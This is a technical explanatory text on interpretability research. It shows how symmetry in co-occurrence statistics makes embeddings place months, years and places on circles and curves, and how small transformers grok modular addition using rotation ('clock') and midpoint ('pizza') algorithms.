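Suppose that agreeing on royalty adds 0.6 to a pair's entry and disagreeing subtracts 0.6, while for gender the amount is 0.3. The entry for "king" and "queen" is $0.6-0.3=0.3$, and the entry for "king" and "man" is −0.3. The eigenvectors of this small matrix are the attributes themselves. One is positive for the two royal words and negative for the others (eigenvalue 2.4), and the other does the same for the two male words (eigenvalue 1.2). The embeddings come out as

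$$\text{king}=(0.77,\,0.55),\quad \text{man}=(-0.77,\,0.55),\quad \text{woman}=(-0.77,\,-0.55),$$

so king − man + woman is (0.77, −0.55), which is exactly where "queen" lies.

Real attributes are not fully independent, but Korchinski and colleagues found that the result holds even with a good deal of noise. It also holds when they remove from the text every pair that illustrates the analogy, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". The attributes can still be recovered from how these words occur with the rest of the vocabulary.

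### Why a symmetric matrix gives a circle

A month has a position in the year rather than a set of yes-or-no attributes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, therefore start from a different property, *translation symmetry*, which means that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are. For example, January and February should have about the same entry as November and December. Storan and colleagues checked this on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average entry for each distance accounted for 87% of the variation between pairs.

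A matrix with this symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors. Place $n$ words around a circle, let $C(d)$ be the entry for words $d$ steps apart, and multiply the matrix by the wave $\cos(kj)$, where $j$ is a word's position. The two words that lie $d$ steps either side of word $i$ together contribute

$$C(d)\,[\cos k(i+d)+\cos k(i-d)]=2\,C(d)\cos(kd)\,\cos(ki).$$

This is the original wave at $i$, multiplied by a number that does not depend on $i$. The same holds at every distance, so the matrix only rescales the wave. The eigenvalue for a wave with $m$ cycles around the circle is

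$$\lambda_m=\sum_{d=0}^{n-1}C(d)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi m d}{n}\right).$$

A sine wave has the same eigenvalue as a cosine wave with the same number of cycles. Embeddings therefore contain sines and cosines in pairs of equal size, and plotting a cosine against its sine gives a circle.

Four seasons are enough to see this happen. Let the entry be 1.0 for a season with itself, 0.3 for adjacent seasons and −0.2 for opposite ones:

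| Winter, spring, summer, autumn | Calculation | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1.0 + 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1.0 + 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.3 | 0.2 |

The pattern with eigenvalue 1.4 is the same for every season, so it does not distinguish them. Centring the embeddings, which means subtracting their average, removes it. The two patterns with eigenvalue 1.2 then place winter at (0.77, 0), spring at (0, 0.77), summer at (−0.77, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.77), on a circle in calendar order. The last pattern raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount. This bends the circle into a saddle, the shape of a Pringles crisp, which researchers have also seen in plots of the months.

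With twelve months there are waves with one cycle a year, two cycles and so on. Their sizes depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decline fits well, and for many evenly spaced points this gives a wave with $n$ cycles the amplitude

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the distance, in half-years, over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of about 2.7. If that takes three months ($\sigma=0.5$), the twice-a-year circle has a little over half the radius of the yearly one. Slow waves dominate, which is why a flat plot of the months shows a simple circle.

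The predicted positions of the months closely match real embeddings. Storan and colleagues compared the predictions for the two largest circles with positions computed from their Wikipedia corpus and found an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Shuffling the month labels lowered it to 0.35. On the yearly circle, neighbouring months were typically 31° apart, compared with 30° for perfect spacing.

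### Years, places and large language models

Unlike months, years do not wrap around, so 1700 and 2020 are far apart and each has neighbours on one side only. Karkada and colleagues show that the eigenvectors are still waves but no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave separates early years from late ones, and the next separates the middle of the period from both ends. Together they trace an open horseshoe, and adding faster waves makes the curve ripple.

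Embeddings from 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia followed the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss those years that co-occurrence no longer depends only on the distance between dates.

The theory also explains why probes can easily read dates and places from embeddings. A weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, so a linear probe can combine the waves to recover the year. Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the probe's error that shrinks as the probe uses more waves, and they find that the error falls at the predicted rate for the years 1900 to 2020. A word2vec-style embedding is a list of vectors and does no reasoning. Since a probe can read the year even from this, a successful probe on a larger model is not evidence that the model reasons about time.

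Karkada and colleagues then examined Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its internal activity at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years formed an open, rippled curve, much like those in the predictions and the Wikipedia embeddings. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading patterns varied slowly across the map. A few features of Gemma's activity had other origins. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so years that share final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar representations. The strongest pattern among the states mostly reflected whether the name had one token or two.

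The proofs cover only word embeddings, so they do not derive the matching shapes seen in larger language models. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complex ones. If larger models build on those early representations, that would explain why the shapes persist.

### Removing the evidence about months

If the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, removing the effect of those sentences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but they actually set the matrix entry for every pair of months to the value expected by chance. This is a slightly cleaner test, since deleting sentences would also change how months occur with other words.

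The circle survived. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months in the right order. Their inner products even came close to the original entries that the researchers had erased. (They left out "May" when finding the circle, since the word is usually a verb.)

The explanation is that the time of year affects many words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that each word $i$ has a peak time $t_i$, and that its probability at time $t$ is

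$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,[1+g(t-t_i)],$$

where $g$ is highest at the peak and averages zero over the year. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j)=P(i)P(j)\,[1+K(t_i-t_j)],$$

where $K$ depends only on the distance between the two peaks. Translation symmetry then follows from the hidden variable and needs no separate assumption. For example, let every word's frequency swing by 80% either side of its average in a smooth yearly wave. Words that peak together then occur together 1.32 times as often as chance predicts, words that peak three months apart do so exactly as often as chance, and words that peak six months apart do so 0.68 times as often.

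Because thousands of words are seasonal, the yearly pattern has a very large eigenvalue. Erasing 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries hardly changes the leading eigenvectors, and the months keep their positions because of how they co-occur with other words.

Karkada and colleagues tested this by computing embeddings for just the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs erased. The months still came out in order. They lost that order when the seasonal words were replaced with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season. This is fairly convincing evidence that the circle is a collective effect of the vocabulary.

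In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with *autoencoders*, networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. The input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lined up with "December", so the presence of one word helped reconstruct the other.

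Their experiments also show that, at least in these networks, the circle results from compression as well as from structure in the data. Narrow autoencoders trained on artificial data with twelve items in a cycle learned the circle. As the number of dimensions approached twelve, the network gave each item its own direction and the circle disappeared.

### How far the theory reaches

The simplest version of the theory assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but when $M$ is computed from Wikipedia, about as many are negative as positive. Karkada and colleagues give a weaker assumption that allows for this, but they used the simpler one to make their predictions. Those predictions usually get the relative sizes of the waves right but the absolute sizes wrong. The exact formulas also require the items to be evenly spaced, as months and years are but US states are not.

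A more basic limitation is that the theory does not describe how a model uses context to separate a word's meanings. A word embedding has to represent "May" the month and "may" the verb with the same vector. When the prompt was only the word, Gemma's representation of "May" was out of place in the circle. When the prompt made clear that the word meant a month, the distortion faded from layer to layer.

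Storan and colleagues extend the theory from cycles to any finite group and to some continuous symmetries, such as rotations of a sphere. One example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Moving every chord up by the same interval, or turning chords upside down so that major becomes minor, leaves the co-occurrence statistics roughly unchanged. This symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in the chord matrix, and the theory's predicted positions matched the embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The match was much weaker, at 0.55, for stars and other objects in the night sky, though that test used four old astronomy books with only 131,000 tokens in total. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same approach to taxonomies, where words co-occur less the farther apart they are on a tree.

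In all these cases the group describes how the words are related in text. The embeddings were not trained to carry out the group's operation, unlike networks trained on modular addition.

### Structure that depends on frequency

The theory takes the co-occurrence statistics as given, but a model has to estimate them from its training text, which contains few examples of rare pairs. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* measured how much this matters for 25 factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. The researchers used each relation's linear map from subject to object to edit the model's representation of the subject, for example to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

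The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training text, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo 1B. This held whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

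Three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on size, and relations that people often write about may differ from others in more than frequency. Models can evidently also answer correctly without a linear map. Given a few examples, OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits worked for only 44% of the stars. These stars and constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average.

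### From geometry to computation

A regular pattern in a model's embeddings can look more useful than it is. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 contained waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every model they examined. A plain count of how often each number appears in the training text contained the same waves, presumably because people favour round numbers.

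Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text scored no better than guessing, even though its ten-number wave was stronger. This can happen if numbers with the same last digit share an average position but are scattered so widely around it that the groups overlap.

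The difference also depended on the data. When the researchers replaced each number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is, the waves remained but the transformer's score fell to chance. The waves therefore needed only the frequencies of the numbers, while the more useful structure needed co-occurrence.

The gaps between points on a circle may also have no meaning. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the ring that the seven days of the week form in Llama 3.1 8B represents time continuously, so that a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might stand for Monday night. When they moved the model's activity steadily around the ring in an early layer, the model's output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Mentioning a time of day shifted a weekday's position by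 at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The gaps between days also stayed empty when they tested nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages.

None of this conflicts with the co-occurrence theory, which predicts only where the seven points lie, not what is between them. Counting forward in whole days would also need only those points. But this does mean that researchers who draw a smooth curve through a model's representations may be adding part of the curve themselves.

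Training histories show more directly that the geometry can form well before the ability to calculate with it. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, followed OLMo 2 7B through its pretraining. The geometry of months, hours and numbers reached half its final strength within 21 billion tokens. The ability to step through them, as in "three months after March", reached the same point after 84 billion or 630 billion tokens, depending on the kind of item. These results don't show whether the model uses the month circle once it can do such sums. Testing that requires patching.

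The geometry may nevertheless make the skill easier to learn. Hong and colleagues trained small models on web text with a few additions mixed in, and added a term to the loss that pulled the numbers towards a helix, a shape that combines circles with a straight line. The term raised accuracy on unseen sums, averaged over training, from 18% to 70%. It brought no gain when the numbers' positions on the helix were scrambled. Imposing the geometry on a model only when it was answering, without training, did not help either. A network still has to learn operations that use the arrangement.

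## How a small transformer learns modular addition

Modular addition is the best-understood case of a network that learns both a circular arrangement and an operation that uses it. The task is well suited to study because researchers can list every possible question, train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on equations of the form $a\circ b=c$, where $\circ$ was an operation such as addition or division modulo 97. Each number was a separate token, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4 or that the tokens stood for numbers at all, so the network had to learn their properties from the equations.

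In the best-known run, a network trained on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly rose above chance until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues named this late rise *grokking*.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For an operation that combines reorderings of five objects, when the training data covered around 25–30% of the table, networks needed 40–50% more training steps to generalise for each percentage point removed. On one of the more complicated formulas, the network never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the table. Plots of the weights for modular addition showed the numbers on a circle, but Power and colleagues did not work out how the network calculated its answers.

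### Addition as rotation

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer learns modular addition. Their main network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It read two numbers and an equals sign and predicted the numbers' sum modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800. Training minimised cross-entropy loss on the answer token and used *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

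The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network calculates sums in four steps:

1. The embedding turns each number $a$ into the pair $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$. This places the numbers on a circle. The *frequency* $k$ is how many times they go round it between 0 and 113.
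2. The attention heads and neurons combine the pairs for $a$ and $b$ into the pair for $a+b$. With $u=w_k a$ and $v=w_k b$ for the two angles, they use the identities

$$\cos(u+v)=\cos u\,\cos v-\sin u\,\sin v,$$
$$\sin(u+v)=\sin u\,\cos v+\cos u\,\sin v.$$

3. The output weights compare the result with every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))=\cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c)+\sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

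4. The network adds these scores over several frequencies. The answer with the highest total gets the highest probability.

So adding two numbers means rotating by one angle and then the other. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113 from large sums, because a full turn ends at the starting point.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, for which the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the one before. The pair for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and the pair for 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

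$$(-0.22)(-0.90)-(-0.97)(-0.43)=-0.22,$$
$$(-0.97)(-0.90)+(-0.22)(-0.43)=0.97,$$

and (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2. The last two steps then score the possible answers, here with frequencies 1 and 2:

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

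With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1.00 and the runners-up score 0.62. With both frequencies, the right answer scores 2.00 and the runners-up score only 0.40. Every wave peaks at the right answer, but different waves give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding them raises the right answer more than any other. If we rescale both sets of scores so that the right answer gets 5, its probability is 0.76 with one frequency and 0.96 with two, so the benefit doesn't come just from larger scores.

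Extra frequencies matter even more modulo 113, where the best wrong answer on any single frequency scores 0.998. At frequency 14, for example, numbers that differ by 8 are almost at the same point on the circle, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one step short of a full turn of 113. An answer that is off by 8 therefore scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but it scores −0.99 at frequency 35. The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on all five, the right answer scores 5.0 and the best wrong answer scores 2.6.

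The identities require the network to multiply waves. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information from each position by the attention it pays to that position. In two of the four heads, the attention was a wave at one of the key frequencies, so its product with the embeddings gave terms such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$. The other two heads mostly made the embeddings' waves larger.

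### Evidence that the network uses the rotations

Nanda and colleagues give four lines of evidence for this algorithm. The first is that waves appear throughout the network. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were substantially present in the embeddings, and later parts of the network used five of them. The attention, the neurons' activity and the output scores also rose and fell periodically as the input numbers changed.

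The weights from the neurons to the output also matched the algorithm. They consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies. According to the algorithm, these patterns should extract $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ from the neurons' activity. The expected wave explained 93–98% of the variation in each of the ten extracted signals. A sum of five terms of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ explained 95% of the variation in the output scores.

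Most individual neurons were also fairly simple. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. The 44 neurons that worked at frequency 14 affected the output only through waves of that frequency.

These results only describe the network, so the most important evidence comes from changing it. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, presumably because the rest was mostly noise and remnants of memorised answers.

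In four more networks with different random starting weights, removing the key frequencies raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11. Giving all 113 answers the same probability would result in a loss of 4.7. Removing all the other frequencies instead lowered the loss to about 0.00000006. Each network used three or four key frequencies, which differed between networks.

This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe because the network's answers depend almost entirely on the circles. The formulas also explain what the network's parts do, which patching alone would not show. The network learned only to predict the token after an equals sign, so training on prediction can produce a structured computation. Researchers disagree about whether every network that learns modular addition carries out the middle steps in the same way.

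### Three phases of training

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could follow its development through two measurements. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the algorithm improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are missing, so it shows how well the network can do by memorisation. The measurements divided the training of the main network into three phases:

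- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The training loss and the excluded loss both fell. The network was learning its training pairs without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** The excluded loss rose, so the network's answers to the training pairs increasingly depended on the algorithm. The restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank. The loss on unseen pairs hardly changed.
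- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The weights shrank sharply, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. The loss on unseen pairs suddenly fell.

The jump in accuracy therefore came after the algorithm had formed. The network is right only if the correct answer has the highest score, and a strong memorised solution can outweigh the algorithm on unseen pairs. Suppose that, on one such pair, the algorithm puts the right answer 2 points ahead of a certain wrong answer, while the memorised solution puts the wrong answer 6 points ahead. If the algorithm's lead grows to 4 and the memorised solution's lead shrinks to 5, the network is still wrong. When the leads reach 5 and 4, it is right. Accuracy can jump if many pairs switch from wrong to right at about the same time, even though both parts change smoothly.

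*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case in networks without attention. Some were trained on so many wrong answers that they never generalised, and one set was right only 0.40% of the time. Their weights still contained waves with roughly the right *phases* (how far each wave is shifted along). Idealised networks built from those phases were right 95.8% of the time. The original networks therefore had much of what they needed to add, but this doesn't mean that they could already do so, because the researchers supplied the clean shape of the waves.

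Nanda and colleagues could not identify the key frequencies until the network had finished training, so their measurements explain the jump only in hindsight. They acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when it would happen.

### Why the general solution replaces the memorised one

A network that has memorised its training pairs already answers them all correctly, so it is not obvious why further training should change its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. With weight decay, training minimises

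$$L=L_{\text{prediction}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the decay. Even when every answer is right, the network can lower the prediction loss by raising the scores of the right answers, which makes it more confident. This usually takes larger weights, which the other term penalises. Training therefore favours the more *efficient* mechanism, meaning the one that produces a given score with smaller weights.

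A memorised solution has to store every training pair, so the squared weight it needs should grow with the dataset, whereas a general algorithm needs the same amount however many pairs it covers. Suppose that memorising takes 0.02 units of squared weight per pair, and that an equally confident general algorithm takes 30 units in total. Memorising then needs less than the general algorithm with 1,000 training pairs (20 units) but more with 3,800 (76 units). The two need the same amount at 1,500 pairs, which Varma and colleagues would call the *critical dataset size*.

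Grokking also requires the general solution to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two ready-made mechanisms whose strengths changed during training. Grokking occurred when the general mechanism was slower to learn but more efficient. When it was less efficient, it never took over, and when both were equally fast to learn, there was no delay.

They then tested four predictions on real transformers that learned addition modulo 113:

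1. **Efficiency.** The researchers trained some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise, and others on so much data that nearly all of their output came from the rotation algorithm. With more data, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, and the others did not.
2. **Ungrokking.** They trained a network on every pair, so that it got everything right, and then continued on a small subset. Below a certain size of subset, accuracy on the other pairs dropped sharply to near zero.
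3. **Independence from weight decay.** The strength of the weight decay hardly affected the accuracy that the network had after ungrokking.
4. **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, some networks should end up with a mixture of both solutions. In at least 6 of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, accuracy on unseen pairs rose late and only part of the way, in one case to 83%.

Ungrokking is the most persuasive of these results. The network had already learned the general solution, and nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted it, yet the network went back to memorising. Correctness alone is evidently not enough for a network to retain an algorithm. Semi-grokking is weaker support because the theory allows it but doesn't require it.

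Efficiency determines which solution a network ends up with, but not which it learns first. Song and Ye (2026) studied this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, using division modulo a prime. For each size of transformer, they measured how long it took to generalise and how long to memorise the same number of random answers. Larger networks memorised much faster. According to the formula that fitted their results, a dataset that fills half of a network's estimated capacity takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise, while one that fills a tenth takes about 37.

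Small networks often generalised without any delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the whole dataset. Grokking became consistent at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising. Song and Ye extrapolated from their results to predict that no size of network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. Grokking therefore seems to be a side effect of memorising faster than generalising, and a network can learn the general solution without it.

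### How much depends on weight decay

The networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with weight decay or *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training. But the million-step run that made grokking famous had no weight decay. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) also reports that a two-layer network without weight decay reached perfect accuracy on unseen sums. That network trained on 80% of all pairs, which makes the general solution easier to find.

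Varma and colleagues call grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent itself also tends towards efficient solutions, though more weakly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay but still possible. This is plausible but doesn't explain every result. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks without weight decay that generalised, then lost the ability to do so after very long training on the same data. This differs from ungrokking, which requires a smaller dataset.

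Other constraints can replace weight decay. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) compared 960 runs on modular arithmetic. With ordinary weight decay, their basic one-layer transformer exceeded 95% accuracy on unseen pairs within 50,000 epochs in only two of ten runs. When they removed weight decay, fixed the length of the network's internal vectors, normalised the output weights and multiplied the output scores by ten, all ten runs succeeded, after 1,240 epochs on average. Fixing the vectors' length was not enough on its own, since no run succeeded without either weight decay or normalised output weights.

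Hampton and colleagues trained 25 two-layer transformers with weight decay. All of them passed 95% accuracy, but 22 later fell below it at least once. Most recovered, and 23 of the 25 were above 95% at the end of training.

The amount of weight decay also matters. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained transformers and simpler networks without attention on addition modulo 97. The simpler networks did best with weight decay of 0.001. At 0.002 they could not learn their training pairs, and at 0.00001 they memorised the pairs but did not generalise within 400,000 steps. Transformers, which were trained with a different version of gradient descent, generalised over a wider range, succeeding in every run with weight decay from 0.1 to 5.

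*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to 297 runs that grokked. The time to generalise depended most steeply on the share of pairs in the training data. It was also proportional to $\lambda^{-0.64}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay, so doubling the decay would shorten it by about 36%. This relation can hold only within the range where the network still learns, as the failures at 0.002 show.

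### Why training finds waves

Efficiency explains why training should favor a general solution, but not why that solution consists of waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find waves just because they can represent modular addition. The paper traces the waves to statistics of the training data, which determine the largest terms in the early changes to the weights.

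This resembles the explanation for the circle of months, where translation symmetry in the data leads to waves. An addition table has a similar symmetry, because a true equation stays true if we raise both $a$ and $c$ by one.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed how two-layer networks without attention learn the task. Each neuron in these networks adds one number for $a$ to one for $b$ and then applies a simple function to the sum. After training, the numbers for each neuron formed a wave with a single frequency $w$ and a phase $\phi$. The neuron's output weights formed a wave with the same frequency and twice the phase.

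If the simple function is squaring, which is the case that He and colleagues use for most of their theory, it is easy to see why the phase doubles:

$$[\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi)]^2=\cos(w(a+b)+2\phi)+\text{other terms}.$$

The square contains the wave for the sum, and its phase is $2\phi$. Many neurons share a frequency but have different phases. When the network adds up their outputs, most of the other terms cancel, which leaves a score proportional to

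$$2\cos(w(a+b-c))+\cos(w(2a-c))+\cos(w(2b-c)).$$

The first term is largest at the right answer. The others peak at $2a$ and $2b$, but are half as strong. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer is 2, while $2a$ is 3 and $2b$ is 1. Summing the score over all three frequencies gives 5.0 for 2, 1.5 each for 3 and 1, and −2.0 for each of the rest. So the neurons can multiply waves without attention, though the result is less clean than the one the identities give.

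Each neuron starts with random weights, which are a mixture of all the frequencies. He and colleagues prove that these frequencies then compete, in a process they compare to a lottery. The frequency that starts out strong, with its phases already close to the doubling relation, grows exponentially faster than the others until it is the only one left. This would explain why networks with different starting weights end up with different frequencies.

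The proof starts from small initial weights and mostly concerns neurons that square their totals, while their experiments mainly used neurons that output zero for negative totals. They also trained mostly on the complete addition table because this made training more stable. With numbers modulo 23, the 512 neurons in their network covered all 11 possible frequencies, whereas the main network of Nanda and colleagues used five out of 56.

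### Other architectures and sizes

Nanda and colleagues repeated their analysis with two-layer networks, different amounts of data, and sums modulo 53 and 109. Every network that trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the rotation algorithm.

Later studies found similar representations in other architectures. Manir and Rupa found that the five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the embeddings' strength in a transformer and about 75% in two networks without attention. They tested only one network of each kind, and one of the transformer's five frequencies was zero, which is a constant rather than a wave.

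They also report that four-layer networks without attention didn't grok in any of five runs, and attribute this to depth. But depth alone can't explain the failure, because four-layer networks in another of their experiments grokked in all five runs. Those networks had more neurons per layer, less weight decay and a higher learning rate.

Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, looked for loops in the embeddings without assuming that the embeddings consist of waves. Their method connects points within some distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records how long each loop lasts before it fills in. In transformers and in networks without attention, a long-lived loop appeared when the network began to generalise, for all three prime numbers they tried. When they scrambled 20% or more of the training answers, their transformers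 did not generalise in the time available. The results were diffuse for images of handwritten digits, which have no cycle to learn.

Modular addition can also produce this geometry in a much larger network. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), whose paper is also called *Grokking*, trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. The embeddings formed a ring, and their strength concentrated in a few frequencies as the network generalised. Skipping the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 then had almost no effect on accuracy, while skipping those in earlier or later layers made accuracy collapse.

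Most of these newer results concern the embeddings, which correspond only to the first step of the algorithm. We would expect a ring if a network adds by rotation, but a word-embedding method that cannot add also learns a ring for the months. There is good evidence that rotation is a common solution, but few studies have traced the whole calculation as closely as Nanda and colleagues did.

### A training set that contains only sums

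The addition networks had advantages that a language model lacks. They were trained only to predict sums, which are a small part of ordinary text. Their training data also covered the problem densely. With 30% of the pairs, each of the 113 numbers appeared in about 67 training examples. The networks generalised to new pairs, but only pairs of numbers they had seen in training.

Another difference was that the main network saw the same 3,800 pairs thousands of times, which made memorising them easy. Nanda and colleagues also trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new random examples at every step. It performed as well on new examples as on old ones throughout training, since it almost never saw the same sum twice. When they limited it to 700 examples, it grokked. So a model that learns a general method won't always show a sudden late improvement, especially if it rarely sees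 the same example again.

Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and speed of learning to matter in larger models too, but in a more complicated way. Their explanation of the sharp jump requires solutions to fall into two distinct groups, one quick to learn but inefficient and the other slow to learn but efficient, with none in between. A language model contains many mechanisms for spelling, grammar, facts and arithmetic, which probably vary widely in both efficiency and speed of learning. It may also have partial solutions to arithmetic, such as rules that cover only small numbers. If the argument from efficiency applies to language models, they should learn a general method for sums that occur in many different forms, and may memorise those that occur in only a few.

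## Other learned solutions, other operations and symbols without fixed meaning

The rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues traced is one way to add. Other networks reach the same perfect accuracy on the same kind of sum, but they may work differently inside. If they do, studying one network closely is little help in understanding the next. If the structure of a task shapes what a network learns, as the algebraic explanation holds, then networks trained on multiplication or card shuffling should learn a different structure from those trained on addition.

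### Averaging points instead of adding angles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention to weight every position equally, which removes the easiest way for a transformer to multiply two waves. These networks still learned to add and still placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues call the rotation algorithm the "clock" and the method they found in the fixed-attention networks the "pizza".

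The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do 1 and 5, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the line from the centre to 3. On a clock, 7 and 11 also add up to 6, and their midpoint lies on the same line extended through the centre towards 9. Every possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

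With $w=2\pi k/59$ for a circle of frequency $k$, the midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The bracket gives a direction at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front gives the distance from the centre, and if it is negative, the midpoint is on the far side. The network therefore has to double the angle and treat both sides of the centre alike. It can do both with absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and stays the same when a point moves to the opposite side. Two neurons are enough for an absolute value, since $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. The score for a possible answer $c$ comes out as roughly

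$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

This is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The score is weak for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums are 6 and 8. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but some come close. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

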